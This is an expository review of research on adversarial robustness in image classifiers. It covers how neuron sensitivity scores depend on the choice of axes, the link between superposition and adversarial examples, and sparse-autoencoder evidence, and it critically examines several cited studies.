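Changing the axes leaves the margin the same for every image and every pair of classes, so every prediction stays the same, but the sensitivity scores can change. Suppose an attack shifts two channels by (3, 4). If one of the new axes points along the shift, the same shift becomes (5, 0). The second channel, which was the more sensitive one, now doesn't change at all. The average change per channel falls from 3.5 to 2.5, although the network is exactly as robust as before.

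The four-channel example shows how much this can matter. Rotating the axes of channels 3 and 4 so that one new axis, A, lies along the shift in pooled activation gives these values.

| | Channel 3 | Channel 4 | Axis A | Axis B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift under attack | +0.5 | +1.2 | +1.3 | 0 |
| Weight difference | −6 | 0 | −2.31 | +5.54 |
| Change in margin | −3 | 0 | −3 | 0 |
| Delta-value | 0.65 | infinite | 1.69 | 0.70 |

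With the original axes, the harmless channel shifts more than the damaging one. With the new axes, all of the shift and damage is on axis A. Axis B doesn't move, yet it now has the lowest delta-value.

Splitting the lost margin among channels has the same problem. If the weight differences for the shift of (3, 4) are −1 and −2, the two channels account for losses of 3 and 8 before the rotation, and 11 and 0 after it. The rotation doesn't change some measures of a whole layer, including centred kernel alignment and the ratio that Khalooei and colleagues used.

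### Why channels aren't arbitrary axes

However, a ReLU acts on each channel separately. If two channels have the values (3, −4), the ReLU turns them into (3, 0). Rotating the values first, as in the example above, gives (−1.4, −4.8), and the ReLU turns both into zero. No later rotation can recover the 3. Rotating the axes before a ReLU therefore changes what the network computes, so training may favor features that line up with channels.

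Elhage and colleagues describe two opposing influences on whether features align with single neurons. A "privileged basis", meaning a set of axes that the network's operations treat specially, encourages alignment. Superposition works against it because there are more features than neurons.

In a ResNet-18, the pooled activations come straight from a ReLU, which acts on each channel separately. This makes the channels special axes, even though the linear last layer would work equally well with other axes. Bau and colleagues found that single channels match human concepts better than random mixtures of channels do, which supports this, although single channels aren't necessarily the best axes.

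The training algorithm may also favour single axes. Anthropic's *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* concerns a part of language models where, in theory, no axis should be special. The researchers found that some are, and they tentatively attribute this to Adam, a common optimiser that rescales each coordinate's update separately. Plain gradient descent does not do this, so an image classifier trained with it would presumably get its special axes only from the ReLUs.

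### Superposition and robustness in small networks

Elhage and colleagues had already found evidence linking superposition to adversarial examples. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, make the stronger claim that superposition is a major cause of adversarial examples, and perhaps the main one.

They first used a toy network that compresses 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstructs them:

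$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}h + b) .$$

Here the features are the inputs, so the researchers know exactly how the network stores each one. They trained 30 such networks, each with rarer features than the last, and attacked each with a single gradient step 10% the size of the average input. Networks with more superposition were generally more vulnerable, but vulnerability dipped where the networks stored features in opposite pairs, which interfere little because a ReLU removes negative readings.

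Making features rarer changes the data as well as the amount of superposition, so this experiment doesn't isolate the effect of superposition. A second experiment avoids that problem by keeping the rarity of the features fixed and training on a mixture of clean and attacked inputs. Adversarial training reduced superposition, and in the networks compared in detail, average interference was about twice as high without adversarial training. But the adversarially trained networks were often more robust than their level of superposition would predict, so the amount of superposition can't be the whole explanation even here.

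### What better reconstruction implies

In a real classifier, nobody knows the features in advance. Gorton and Lewis therefore used sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that learn to rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a long list. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, give the standard form. For activations $x$, the autoencoder computes

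$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x + b), \qquad x' = W_{\text{dec}}z ,$$

and training minimises

$$\lVert x - x'\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_j |z_j| .$$

The list $z$ is longer than $x$, and each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature. The first term of the loss penalises errors in the reconstruction $x'$, and the second pushes most entries of $z$ to zero. Another version, TopK, keeps only the $k$ largest entries of $z$.

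Gorton and Lewis trained autoencoders on ImageNet ResNet-18s that other researchers had adversarially trained at L2 limits of 0, 1, 3 and 5. (They list layer widths of 256 to 2,048 channels, which match a ResNet-50, so either the widths or the network's name is wrong.) With $k$ set to 8, 16 or 32, the more robust the network was, the better the autoencoders reconstructed its activations.

Gorton and Lewis infer that robust networks have less superposition because autoencoders reconstruct their activations with lower error. Reconstruction is harder when a network has more features, more of them are active at once and they overlap more. Gorton and Lewis could think of no other change in the network that would lower the error.

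Better reconstruction by an autoencoder may mean only that a layer has fewer features active at once. For example, two layers could each have 512 channels, with one feature per channel and no superposition. In the first, every image gives each channel a value of +1 or −1 at random. In the second, every image activates 16 random channels, at about +5.7 or −5.7, and leaves the rest at zero. Every channel in both layers has a mean of zero and a variance of one, so standardising the activations, as Gorton and Lewis did, makes no difference. An autoencoder that can use 32 features at a time can reconstruct the second layer perfectly but not the first.

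Activations that vary in fewer directions are easier to reconstruct. Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, found that adversarial training of the language model GPT-2 Small lowered the autoencoder's reconstruction error by 2.65% and concentrated the activations' variation in fewer directions. Elimadi treats the second result as independent support for the first, but it could equally be the cause. An earlier study, *Feature Purification* (2020), interpreted the same kind of result differently. It found that robust networks' features could reconstruct images more sparsely than standard networks' features could, and attributed this to robust features being "purer".

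Bereska and colleagues estimated the number of features more directly. They worked out each autoencoder feature's share $p_j$ of the total activation and computed

$$F = e^{H(p)}, \qquad H(p) = -\sum_j p_j \ln p_j .$$

Four features with equal shares have an effective count $F$ of 4. If one has a share of 70% and the others 10% each, $F$ is about 2.6. Dividing $F$ by the number of channels gives the measure of superposition.

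In a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, adversarial training reduced the feature count by up to half in the early layers but raised it by up to four times in the late ones. In a network a quarter as wide, the late layers showed no such rise. Across many smaller networks, adversarial training tended to add features when the task was easy for the network's size and remove them when it was hard.

This contradicts a general rule that adversarial training reduces superposition, but it may not contradict the ImageNet result. Distinguishing a thousand classes is much harder for a ResNet-18 than distinguishing ten, so a reduction in superposition on ImageNet would fit Bereska and colleagues' pattern. However, they used attack strengths from 0.1 to 0.3. If these are per-pixel limits, expressed as fractions of the pixel range, even the weakest is about three times the usual 8/255, and their networks may have learned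 something quite different from those in other studies.

### Which perturbations work, and on which networks

Superposition would be a more useful explanation if it predicted particular attacks. Stevinson and colleagues tested this with a small linear network that has to pick the class with the most evidence in its input. The network has fewer hidden dimensions than classes, so the class directions must overlap. If $W_e$ is the matrix that maps the input to the hidden layer, and $w_j$ and $w_k$ are the directions of the true and the target class, then the best small perturbation is

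$$\delta \propto W_e^{\top}(w_k - w_j) .$$

PGD found nearly the same perturbations as the formula, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97. This agreement is expected, because the formula is the gradient of the margin and PGD follows gradients. It would also hold in a linear network without superposition.

The arrangement of the features can predict which inputs an attack changes, and can explain perturbations that look arbitrary. Suppose classes 1 and 2 have the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and an attacker wants to turn class 1 into class 2. The attack changes the evidence for class 3 in proportion to the overlap between that class's direction and (−1, 1). If class 3 has the direction (0.71, 0.71), the overlap is zero and the attacker leaves its evidence unchanged. If it has the direction (0.71, −0.71), the overlap is −1.41 and the attacker also lowers the evidence for class 3, even though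 it is neither the true class nor the target.

In these small networks, superposition also affected how many attacks succeeded. With two hidden dimensions, robust accuracy fell from 98.7% for two classes to 11.1% for eight. The number of classes alone doesn't explain this drop, because a network with ten classes and five dimensions had 87.2% robust accuracy.

The arrangement of features also explained when attacks transferred from one network to another. When the classes' inputs were independent, networks with different random starting points arranged their features differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When the inputs were linked in pairs, 33% transferred. When the links covered all the classes and forced nearly the same arrangement on every network, 98% transferred.

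Rotating all the features together does not change the attacks, which Stevinson and colleagues prove for their linear networks using the same identity as the rotation argument above. Two networks can therefore have the same best attack on every input but completely different channel scores.

They then tested larger image classifiers, mainly vision transformers, with a narrow layer inserted before the class scores. For each attack, they compared the change in every class's score, except those of the true and target classes, with the change predicted from the overlaps between class directions. The results below are for CIFAR-10 at an epsilon of 2/255.

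| Dimensions in narrow layer | Average overlap of class directions | Correlation with predicted pushes | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

ResNet-50s showed the same trend, with the correlation falling from 0.80 to 0.33. Part of the high correlation in two dimensions is unavoidable because there are few ways to move. If the class directions were evenly spread, a random movement that favoured the target over the true class would score about 0.64 on average.

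The robust accuracies are more of a problem for the theory. Widening the layer from two dimensions to ten removed most of the overlap between classes but raised robust accuracy by only 2.3 points. As a share of clean accuracy, robust accuracy fell from 20% to 15%. Stevinson and colleagues cite the steady robust accuracy as evidence that lost capacity doesn't cause the vulnerability. But by the same reasoning, superposition in this layer doesn't cause most of it either. It seems to influence which perturbation works rather than whether one does. Superposition in earlier layers could still be the cause, and the researchers claim only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, not necessary.

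### Features dropped rather than steadied

If adversarial training does reduce superposition, it may do so by making the network discard features. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, tested this in the same kind of toy network as Gorton and Lewis, again with 100 features and 20 dimensions. Elimadi multiplied 30 of the features by 6.0 to represent robust features and the other 70 by 0.2 to represent non-robust ones.

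The adversarially trained network dropped only the 70 weak features at all four levels of rarity tested. The standard network kept all 100 features at the two levels where features were rarest, so it had room for the weak ones, and adversarial training removed them.

The match is less impressive than it sounds, because the design made the weak features nearly impossible to defend. The attacker's budget was 10% of the average size of the whole input, or roughly 0.9 to 1.4. A weak feature never exceeds 0.2, so the attacker had several times the budget needed to erase or fake one. Dropping a weak feature also adds little to the loss, since an error in proportion to a feature's size adds 900 times as much for a strong feature as for a weak one. The network only reconstructs its inputs, so the weak features also aren't "useful" as Ilyas and colleagues use the word, which is for features that predict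 a label. Elimadi calls the set-up an approximation for this reason.

In a version with equally strong features, adversarial training also made the network drop more of them. But Elimadi chose the four levels of rarity because the effect was consistent there, and the two kinds of network behaved more alike outside that range.

Even so, the experiment suggests that channel scores may also fall after adversarial training because channels lose weak features, without the remaining features becoming steadier. Suppose a channel's output is the sum of a strong feature and a weak one. In the standard network, an attack shifts the strong feature by 0.2 and the weak one by 0.8, so the channel's sensitivity is 1.0. If adversarial training removes the weak feature, the sensitivity falls to 0.2, although the strong feature is no steadier than before. Similarly, pruning a channel can lower a network's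 average vulnerability without making the remaining channels steadier.

Dividing by the channel's normal spread wouldn't reveal the difference. A weak feature contributes little to the spread but can contribute most of the shift, so removing it lowers the normalised score too. The drop in worst-case sensitivity that Guo and colleagues measured could therefore come partly from lost features.

Dropped features are unlikely to fully explain the lower sensitivity, however. Zhang and colleagues found lower sensitivity from the first convolutional layer to the last, but Bereska and colleagues found that late layers can gain features. If both results hold for the same network, either its late channels became less sensitive in some other way, or their fragile features were replaced with a larger number of robust ones.

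Bereska and colleagues propose training one autoencoder on both a standard network and an adversarially trained one, so that the two share a list of features. Researchers could then see which features the robust network had lost, and whether the ones it kept shifted less under attack.

### Scoring the features themselves

The natural next step is to compute neuron sensitivity on an autoencoder's features instead of on channels. Rotating the layer's axes wouldn't change this score if the autoencoder's directions rotated with them. No published study appears to have computed it for an image classifier, though several have done similar work.

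Gorton and Lewis counted how many autoencoder features were active on clean and attacked images. In the last stage of the ResNet, PGD raised the average from 126 to 351, while a single-step attack raised it only to 128. They take the increase as a sign that attacks exploit interference. It could also occur because the autoencoder was trained on clean images and uses more features to represent any unusual input. Counting active features on images with random noise would help distinguish the two explanations.

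Stevinson and colleagues included noise in an exploratory comparison on the image encoder of a CLIP model. They compared the number, overlap and strength of the active features in each layer, but didn't score individual features. They also checked that the autoencoder preserves the effect of the attack. When they replaced one layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, the model still misclassified 98% to 99% of attacked images for three of the four layers tested, and 89% for the last.

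*SALVE* (2025) scores classes instead, by suppressing autoencoder features in an image classifier and measuring how quickly accuracy falls for each class. Ten autoencoders with different random starting points learned different features but gave nearly identical accuracy curves. This suggests the scores are reproducible, but the test didn't involve adversarial images.

*Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) comes closest to a sensitivity score for single features. It studies a model that answers questions about images and gives each feature an "attack score", the feature's average activity on attacked images minus its average on clean ones. Activity combines the feature's peak strength with the number of image regions where it is active. Rises and falls in activity can cancel out in this score, as they can in the magnitudes that Bai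 and colleagues measured.

The score is meant to detect attacks by counting how many high-scoring features an image activates. Detection became reliable only with at least 128 of the 32,768 features. If attacks on classifiers are similar, a short list of features will not account for them, just as a short list of channels does not.

Feature scores would also depend on the autoencoder's settings. In a small test network, Bereska and colleagues found that with a weak sparsity penalty, the number of features kept growing as they enlarged the autoencoder's dictionary, because the autoencoder split single features into several. Splitting would divide a feature's shift among several scores, so each would look more stable than the original feature.
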